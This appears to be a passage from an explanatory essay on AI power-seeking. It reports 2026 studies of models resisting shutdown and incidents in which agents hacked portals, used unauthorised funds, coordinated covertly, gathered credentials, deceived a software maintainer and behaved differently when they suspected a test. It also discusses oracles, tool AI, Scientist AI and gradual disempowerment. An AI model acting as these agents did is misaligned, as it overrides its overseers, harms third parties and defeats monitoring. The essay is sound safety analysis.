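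Palisade then told the models explicitly that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Chin reports that most models resisted less often, but Grok 4 still interfered about 90% of the time, so ambiguous instructions can't be the whole explanation. Models also resisted more when they learned that they would never run again. This could reflect a wish to survive or an attempt to finish their work, since never running again would prevent both. Palisade's paper appeared in a journal in 2026 under a new title that emphasized unfinished work, *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*.

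A model may also reject a genuine order to stop as fake. Azarm and colleagues sent their models a security alert that told them to abandon their task and included a code to prove it was authentic. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts and GPT-5.2 about 40%. Claude's stated reason was that someone could have copied the code from its original instructions. The alerts were genuine, but the suspicion had some basis, since anyone could sabotage an agent that stopped whenever a message told it to.

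*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) took recordings of agents at work, inserted an order to stop at various points, and had seven models decide what to do next. The models could check who had sent the order by asking for its digital signature to be verified. In 63,000 tests, they failed to comply 0.8% of the time when repairing software, 3.6% when doing command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded conversations with real developers. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to comply at most 0.3% of the time in each setting.

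Without the signature check, Qwen's rate on the command-line tasks was 47.5%, and Fable 5's rose from 0 to 23%. The team also hid fake orders in files that the agents had to read. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which nearly always obeyed real orders, also obeyed 26 of the 32 fake ones, while Qwen obeyed none. Much of what looks like resistance to shutdown may therefore be caution about who sent the order.

But some models carried on even after the order was shown to be genuine. In the developer conversations, 61% of the failures to comply came after the check had confirmed the signature. Many of these agents wrote that they were putting the task first. Another model, Kimi K3, was told to stop because it had nearly used up its budget, and it treated this as a reason to "quickly apply the fix".

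In all three settings, models were most obedient when the order included a statement that the task had been cancelled. Cancelling the task removes an agent's reason to resist if it wants to finish its work, but not if it wants to keep running. This suggests that unfinished work matters more to these models than survival. The tests can't show whether an agent would try to prevent people from giving the order, so one that manipulated its operator into never wanting to stop it would get a perfect score.

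### What agents did in 2026

Agents have also misbehaved when nobody was testing whether they would. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October 2026, most of them from May or June. One model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused its request. Another needed to make a payment and used a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. Both models had considered in their written reasoning whether this was ethical, and the second decided that the money was "effectively abandoned". In the most recent case, an AI that OpenAI used as a grader tried to file fraudulent reports on its findings.

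In June an OpenAI agent also broke into the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Portal and gained access to public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026) reports that the agent was working on a health research task at the time. OpenAI took months to disclose the breach, which Australia's prime minister called "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

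OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a fuller account of the July break-in. Agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave each other messages, then shared discoveries and divided up the work. They were stuck on very hard problems, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198, out of 898 in the test, that OpenAI's models had never solved. Most of the agents had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating, but they kept going for days because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it.

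The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience that month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise, with internet access on and the developers' filters against hacking switched off. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, and edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

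### Ambition or over-persistence?

All these agents sought power in a limited sense, because they gained or tried to gain access that their overseers had not allowed. We can judge their ambition by whether they took more access than the task needed and whether they tried to keep it afterwards.

Most of the cases look like over-persistence. As far as the reports show, the agents in the hospital and wallet cases took what they needed for the job and sought nothing else. AISI thinks its agents acted as they did mainly because they kept trying to solve a hard exercise. In some runs, faulty instructions had led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed by permitted means. But AISI admits this isn't a full explanation, since agents with everything they needed sometimes behaved the same way. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive outsiders, but according to OpenAI, the instructions did specify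 which networks they could attack and named several systems that were off limits.

Commentators disagreed about how much comfort to take from this. The newsletter Transformer compared the Hugging Face agents to a student who would do anything to pass an exam, but still called the incident a textbook case of misalignment. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told Fortune (2026) that it showed no sign of scheming, in which a model pretends to pursue one goal while pursuing another. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* replies that people feared exactly this, an AI that goes wrong by doing what it was told, because the imaginary paperclip AI was only following an order to make paperclips. That's a good answer to anyone who thinks an AI must rebel to be misaligned. The two cases still differ, because an exam ends and the paperclip AI could always make more paperclips.

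Some of the Hugging Face agents did more than they needed to pass the exam. OpenAI says that they stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect passwords, access and information that might be useful to the group. This is close to what the instrumental convergence thesis predicts, because they gathered means before they knew how they would use them. Other agents refused to take part. One called the activity "clearly unethical", and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. It is hard to attribute a single fixed ambition to a model whose copies disagreed like this.

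Two other cases resemble attempts at survival or independence. In the first, OpenAI's agents left messages for each other on a German wiki, and when the administrator began deleting pages, one agent made a backup page designed to last longer (eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*). It did this to protect notes that would help with its work. In the second, which OpenAI disclosed in September, an agent removed the "obligation to be subservient" (Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The phrase alone isn't enough to establish whether the agent wanted independence or found the obligation an obstacle to its task.

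None of these cases clearly shows an agent trying to gain lasting power for a purpose of its own. But an ambitious AI would have reason to wait until it was stronger, which weakens this as evidence that no such agent exists.

### Why the rates can't be compared

These results are hard to rank, or to read as a sign that AI is getting better or worse, because the researchers counted different things. For example, in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, Zvi Mowshowitz cites AISI's figures for how often models try to cheat on its tests. Cheating may involve no attempt to gain power.

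| Source | What counts as a case | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | Taking a shortcut, usually a forbidden one | 5.1% of runs |
| Azarm and colleagues | Seeking power that the task doesn't need | 0 to 5.6% of tasks, depending on the model |
| Biyani and colleagues | Failing to stop when told to | 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on the setting |
| Anthropic's study of 2025 | Blackmailing an executive | Up to 96% of runs |
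| AISI | Unauthorised action against real people or organisations | 8% of runs |
| Mowshowitz, citing AISI | Trying to cheat on a test | 7.8% for Mythos Preview, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol |

Small scoring decisions can greatly change a model's measured rate. Azarm and colleagues recorded refusals to obey the security alert separately from power-seeking. Claude Opus 4.6 had a power-seeking rate of only about 1%, but it refused the alert more often than the other six models, so it would have looked the worst if they had counted the two together. A model's behavior can also vary greatly between settings. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise computer systems during the cybersecurity test could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get.

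Rates in real use seem much lower. According to the newsletter AI News, OpenAI used an AI monitor to review tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents. The monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, at most about one per 10,000 runs, and none of the highest severity. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access. Claude found four serious incidents that the company already knew about, but no others as serious.

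These figures are low partly because agents have nothing to gain by breaking the rules in most real jobs, while researchers put a temptation in every test. The figures also depend on AI monitors noticing misbehaviour by other AI systems, sometimes copies of themselves. Lists of incidents are even harder to turn into rates. 80,000 Hours reports that the evaluation organisation METR catalogued 44 cases of agents knowingly overstepping their instructions. These cases show that agents do this, but we can't tell how often without knowing how many runs went well.

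### When a model suspects a test

If models behave more carefully when they think they are being tested, a low rate of power-seeking in tests may be a poor guide to how they behave in use. Anthropic's Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. It did so most often in the scenarios most relevant here, such as those about resisting shutdown (Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*).

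A model can behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. In Anthropic's blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive 55% of the time when it said it believed the situation was real, and 6.5% of the time when it said it was in a test. AISI tested whether newer Claude models would sabotage safety research, and said it couldn't rule out that they behaved differently because they knew it was a test.

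Tests could understate how often a model breaks the rules if it behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 5% of the tasks it believes are real and in 0.1% of those it suspects are tests, and it suspects nine tests in ten. Researchers would measure a rate of about 0.6%. If the model never suspected a test in ordinary use, its rate there would be 5%, about eight times as high.

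Researchers have tried to make tests more realistic so that models are less likely to recognise them. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of suspicion in only 11 of 1,680 transcripts, though a model may suspect a test without writing it down. Biyani and colleagues asked other AI models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. Transcripts based on standard benchmarks scored about 0.95 or higher, while the developer conversations scored 0.79, about the same as transcripts of genuine use. Models failed to stop in only 1.4% of the developer conversations, so recognising the test probably doesn't fully explain why they rarely fail to shut down.

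A model that suspects it is being tested might also behave worse, if it decides that its victims are imaginary. During AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 reasoned that the website it was using was "genuinely real", but it seems to have concluded that the developers it was deceiving were part of the exercise (iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*). AISI could not be certain how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test, and said the evidence so far was mixed. If the agent did believe this, we can infer less from its behaviour about how it would treat people it knew to be real.

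### From a percentage to a million runs

In a million runs, a rate of 5% would mean 50,000 cases and a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000. A million runs is a modest number, since OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions inside one company.

To apply a test result to real use, we also need to know how often the same situation arises. Suppose the permitted route fails in one job in a hundred, and agents then take a forbidden shortcut about 18% of the time, as they did in the blocked version of *Instrumental Choices*. That would mean about 1,800 cases in a million jobs. Most might be as minor as taking another team's credits, and people could easily fix them.

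A small test also can't rule out rare shortcuts, even when a model gets a perfect score. GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts in 168 runs, but a model that took one in 1.8% of runs would have about a 5% chance of the same result. We therefore can't confidently rule out a rate of 18,000 shortcuts per million runs. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in a million, researchers would need about three million runs without a shortcut.

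This arithmetic treats each run as independent, but agents can influence one another. At Hugging Face, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code until another posted a message telling it to go ahead. If a thousand agents misbehave in a million runs, the rate is 0.1% whether they each take a few credits or break into a company together, but the break-in would do much more damage.

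## Would an AI without ambition be safe?

Most of the agents that misbehaved in 2026 seem to have wanted only to finish a task, but they were still pursuing goals. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, observes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that some even coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. He wants to build highly intelligent systems that have no goals of their own. Others have made similar proposals, which differ in whether they take away an AI's motive, its means or both.

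### Oracles

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the word "oracle" for an AI that only answers questions. A superintelligent oracle might design a vaccine, but people would have to make it and decide whether to use it. They could limit the oracle's means further by sealing off its computer and checking its answers. Some answers are easy to check. People may have no practical way to find the two prime factors of a 600-digit number, but they can check the oracle's answer by multiplying the factors on any laptop.

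These precautions don't change what the oracle wants. Suppose it wants its answers to be correct. As the writer Gwern Branwen notes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Bostrom worried that an oracle might steer its users towards easy questions, or change the world to make it easier to predict. For example, an oracle forecasting the price of bread could make its job easier by persuading the government to fix the price.

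An oracle can also affect events without wanting to. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing if its customers stay calm and a 95% chance if they panic, and they will panic if the oracle puts the chance above 20%. A forecast of 2% would keep them calm and a forecast of 95% would make them panic, so either would be accurate. An oracle that cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer either, so something else will determine which forecast it gives, and therefore whether the bank is likely to survive. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) looks for a rule that would settle such cases without leaving the oracle any discretion.

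### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" in 2011. His example was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes, shows the user the best one and leaves the driving to them. An agent would make the same calculation and then act on the result. Karnofsky argued that a tool has no reason to trick anyone, because it doesn't choose what to display in order to achieve a goal.

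This removes the motive only if the program works out its answer separately from deciding how to present it. In *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, an online discussion of the proposal, one participant imagined an AI that has to get rid of a patient's disease. It tells the patient that they will soon die in agony, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone. A defender of tool AI replied that this system is an agent, since it chose its words for their effect. But the defender admitted that the more precisely they tried to define a tool, the less confident they became that most powerful AI would consist of tools.

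A tool can regain the means to act if people stop checking what it recommends. Its summary of a plan might also leave out a drawback that matters to them. According to *Tools want to become agents*, when someone asks a tool for the best plan using the resources they have, the most powerful of those resources may be the tool itself. The best plan may then be to put the AI in charge, and the tool could recommend this without any wish for power.

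Even good advice can have bad results when everyone follows it. Branwen points out that people often accuse navigation apps of making traffic worse. Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a city each morning by one of two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow one that takes a minute for every 100 cars on it. The drivers split evenly, so everyone's journey takes 65 minutes. Then a new link lets drivers use both narrow roads and avoid both wide ones. An app correctly tells each driver that this is quicker. When all 4,000 follow its advice, the journey takes 80 minutes, and no driver could save time by ignoring the app.

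### Separate services

The engineer Eric Drexler suggested in 2019 that superintelligence might be many separate services instead of a single mind. One service might design a drug, another predict its side effects and another plan the factory. Each would have a limited task, which restricts its ambition, and only the access the task requires, which restricts its means. Together they could do anything a single superintelligence could, including develop better services.

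Someone could still connect the services and give the whole collection a goal. Drexler did not deny this. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying he took it for granted that worries about agents were important. The services might also fail to stay separate, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face incident. But those agents were all attempting the same test, so they had more reason to cooperate than a drug designer and a factory planner would.

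### Scientist AI

Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build what he calls Scientist AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, goals and ways to affect the world. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and it could only estimate how likely statements are to be true. A chess program has a goal in their sense because it prefers winning to losing, while a program that only estimates each player's chance of winning does not.

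Scientist AI would consider many theories that might explain its data, giving more weight to simpler ones and to those that predict the data well. Each extra bit needed to state a theory would halve its weight. It would then use these weights to average the theories' predictions. Suppose two theories about a new chemical are equally simple and fit the data equally well, but one puts the chance that it is poisonous at 1% and the other at 61%. Scientist AI would answer 31%, whereas an ordinary neural network might settle on one theory and answer 1% or 61%.

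LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains how Scientist AI's training is supposed to keep it from acquiring goals. An ordinary language model learns to continue a tyrant's speech as the tyrant would. Scientist AI would record only that the tyrant gave the speech and then try to explain why, so it could learn about the desire for power without imitating it. Its training would also never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. Developers could not choose between versions by how accurate their forecasts proved after release, because this would favour versions that made self-fulfilling forecasts.

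Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove an upper limit on the chance that this training produces a dangerous predictor:

Chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

- R is the proportion of possible predictors that are dangerous before training favours any of them. Bengio and colleagues group the predictors by how far they are from the ideal answers, and use the group with the highest proportion.
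- C is the most that training can multiply this proportion.

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The theorem doesn't provide either number. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a predictor could cause a great disaster only by giving many false reassurances that fit together, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards this.

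The case for safety depends on whether they are right about R and C. False reassurances, like the steps of a takeover, need not be independent. A single fault in the network, such as a tendency to underrate one kind of danger, could produce every false reassurance that a disaster required. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that a network might contain a hidden goal that it never puts into words, but argue that it would have to distort many answers to do great harm. Their proof does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build with the predictor.

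By late 2026 Scientist AI was still a design. The 2026 paper specifies what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but not how to achieve it. LawZero has also run experiments on existing models. In one, researchers disturbed language models' internal calculations for one sentence, and the models could tell which sentence it was. Some training methods involve similar disturbances, so a model might use them to tell that it is in training. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail that blocks other AI systems' actions if they seem too risky.

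Today's language models may not be consistent enough to do this job well. *Latent Coherence* (2026) notes that their probability judgements break simple rules, such as the rule that the chances of something happening and not happening must add up to 100%. Suppose a model estimates a 2% chance that a bridge will collapse under a lorry. When asked about causes, it estimates a 10% chance of a hidden crack, and a chance of collapse of 50% with a crack and 1% without. These last three figures imply a 5.9% chance of collapse. A guardrail with a 5% limit would therefore stop the lorry or let it cross depending on how someone asked the question.

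A working Scientist AI could also become part of an agent. A short program could prompt it to predict what a person trying to get rich would do next, carry out that action, feed the result back and repeat. The predictor would still have no goals, but the combined system would pursue money as persistently as any agent.

### Why tools become agents

Branwen argues that people will keep making such changes because agents are more useful. If an AI and its human supervisor each spend an hour on a decision, removing the supervisor halves the total time. If the AI needs only a minute, removing the supervisor makes the process 61 times faster. So the faster the AI becomes, the more a firm gains by removing the supervisor.

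People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, the human players at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes were deciding more and more games, including mistakes such as clicking on the wrong square.

His other argument is that acting helps a system to learn. A doctor who can order tests will usually make better diagnoses than one who only reads the notes. An agent can also choose to do nothing except answer questions, so in principle it can always do at least as well as a tool. But this assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, and it ignores any harm the agent does. Language models also gain much of their ability just from predicting text. Much successful software is still passive, and few people want a spreadsheet, for example, to make payments on its own.

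The rapid spread of agents in 2025 and 2026 mostly supports Branwen. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that AI companies build agents because agents make business sense and users want them. Even Bengio has responded to the demand. Rob Wiblin, introducing a 2026 interview with him, says the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI used to be that "the world wants agents". Bengio now thinks he can turn his predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt the design would work that well in practice and warn that it may arrive too late to matter.

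Firms still have reasons to keep a person responsible. Branwen mentions regulation, the fear of rare disasters, and the risk that many copies of a system will fail in the same way. Firms can also be liable for what their AI does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

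But the person responsible for a decision need not be the one who makes it. A firm can have a manager sign whatever the AI decides. Branwen reports signs that pressure of work was leading the people who oversaw American military drones to approve decisions without scrutiny. Liability gives firms a reason to be careful about which decisions they hand to an AI, especially where mistakes are expensive and easy to trace, but it doesn't ensure that anyone understands the decisions the AI makes.

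### Ambitious people with obedient AI

An AI that does whatever it is told serves the ambitions of whoever controls it. Someone who wants to seize a country usually needs many people to help, and those people can refuse. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted to storm the Russian parliament, but officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to do it, and the coup collapsed within days.

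Governments need police officers, soldiers and officials, who can question orders and who come from the population they might have to attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove this protection by doing more and more of their work. The paper notes that governments would find AI systems attractive partly because, if successfully controlled, the systems would not take bribes, build up their own power or challenge authority on principle. AI systems could also watch the population closely enough to stop protests before they became dangerous to the government.

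AI could also make a coup easier to keep secret. Suppose each person who knows about a plot has a 1% chance of revealing it, independently of the others. A plot that needs 1,000 people has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of staying secret. If AI can do the work of all but ten of them, the chance is about 90%.

The plotters would still need control of the right AI systems, and those systems would need access to weapons or communications. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that people could use Scientist AI to plan how to suppress political opponents. They propose a guardrail that blocks answers that seem too likely to cause harm, but people who control the system might be able to turn the guardrail off.

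Another proposal, discussed in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), is to design agents that obey the law even if their users order them to break it. Such an agent could refuse to join a coup, as the Alpha officers did. This need not make it hard to control, since an officer who refuses to fire on a crowd can still accept dismissal. The protection is weaker against people who can change the law. In March 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws without it, so an AI that only followed the law might have obeyed his government.

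### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without anyone trying to take it. Kulveit and colleagues make the argument in six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them this way deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also just by being needed. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content.
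3. If AI does the work instead, people will have less influence of both kinds.
4. Some institutions already reward harmful behaviour, such as selling addictive products, and AI may be better at it than people are.
5. Problems in one institution spread to others. For example, companies that grow rich by replacing workers can use the money to lobby against laws that would protect those workers.
6. In the end people may be unable to influence what happens or command resources, perhaps even the resources they need to survive.

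None of these steps requires an AI that wants power, because each AI could be doing exactly what its user asked. A firm that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government that relies on human soldiers and planners may fall behind its rivals.

The best evidence for the third step comes from countries that depend on oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that governments respond less to their citizens when they rely less on taxing them. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Dependence on taxpayers therefore can't be the only thing that keeps a government responsive, though Norway's government still needs people to staff its offices, courts and army.

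People might also notice the problem and vote to stop it, for example by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this could leave citizens dependent on a government that no longer depends on them. That danger is real but not inevitable, since pensioners already live on public money and governments still compete for their votes. It is less clear whether votes would still constrain a government that could ignore them without facing strikes, unpaid taxes or a mutiny.

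Another objection is that people would own the AI systems, and if the systems did what their owners wanted, the owners could ask them to predict where this was leading and help prevent it. This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, since some owners might keep it. But very few people might own the systems, and even an owner who saw the danger might be unable to slow down alone. For example, a country that expects its rivals to automate their armies gains little safety by keeping human soldiers.

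*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that these scenarios assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose their power. Mass unemployment could lead to unrest, bans or a fall in investment before the process was complete. So the scenarios describe a pressure that could permanently disempower people, but they give no good estimate of how likely that is. Kulveit and colleagues call for better measures of how much influence people still have, such as how many major corporate decisions AI makes.

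### A company that can't judge its advice

Suppose a supermarket chain uses an AI to advise its managers on yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to stock a product or close a shop. The AI has no ambition and would stop at once if anyone told it to. At first it is right less often than the managers, but it then improves, while they get worse because they have less practice. If the AI and the managers make mistakes independently, we can calculate how often the managers are right when they disagree with it.

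| | AI is right | Managers are right | Managers are right when the two disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 80% | 90% | 69% |
| Year 3 | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Year 6 | 99% | 80% | 4% |

In the first year the managers should usually trust their own judgement. By the sixth, overruling the AI is a mistake 24 times out of 25, so a sensible manager stops doing it. A rival chain that has dropped human approval can also restock its shelves the same day, while this one waits two days for a signature, so its directors drop approval too.

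Now suppose the AI's instructions are to maximise profit over the next three years. It closes village shops that would have become profitable in the fifth year, and cuts the training of butchers and buyers because the savings come sooner than the harm. The managers see only that profits are up. They still have the legal right to overrule the AI or switch it off, but nobody in the company can now order stock for 400 shops without it. If they replace it with another AI, they won't be able to judge that one's advice either.

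The company has other ways to keep some control. The directors can judge the AI by its results, just as a patient who knows nothing about surgery can compare surgeons by how many of their patients survive. They could also have managers run a few shops without the AI to keep in practice, and use a second AI from a different supplier to look for problems. With an honest predictor like Scientist AI, they could ask what would happen in the fifth year. But comparing results works badly when the harm takes years to appear, and practice and a second AI cost money that a rival may not spend.

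One badly run supermarket chain isn't a catastrophe, because customers can shop elsewhere and a regulator can intervene. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the other chains, the banks that lend to them and the regulator might all come to depend on advice they couldn't judge.

### What the absence of ambition changes

An AI without ambition has no reason to resist correction by hiding its faults, behaving well only until it is stronger, or copying itself to escape being switched off. People can therefore improve it by trial and error, as engineers have made aircraft safer by investigating crashes. Its lack of ambition removes the danger that most worried Carlsmith, a capable opponent that resists being stopped.

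An AI's lack of ambition doesn't stop ambitious people from misusing it, and a would-be dictator might find a perfectly obedient system more useful than one with its own goals. Lack of ambition also doesn't prevent honest mistakes, or stop a competitor from turning the same system into an agent. Being able to switch an AI off protects people only as long as they can manage without it. If an AI runs a country's electricity supply and stops whenever an engineer tells it to, the country is still in trouble if no engineer remembers how to run the grid.
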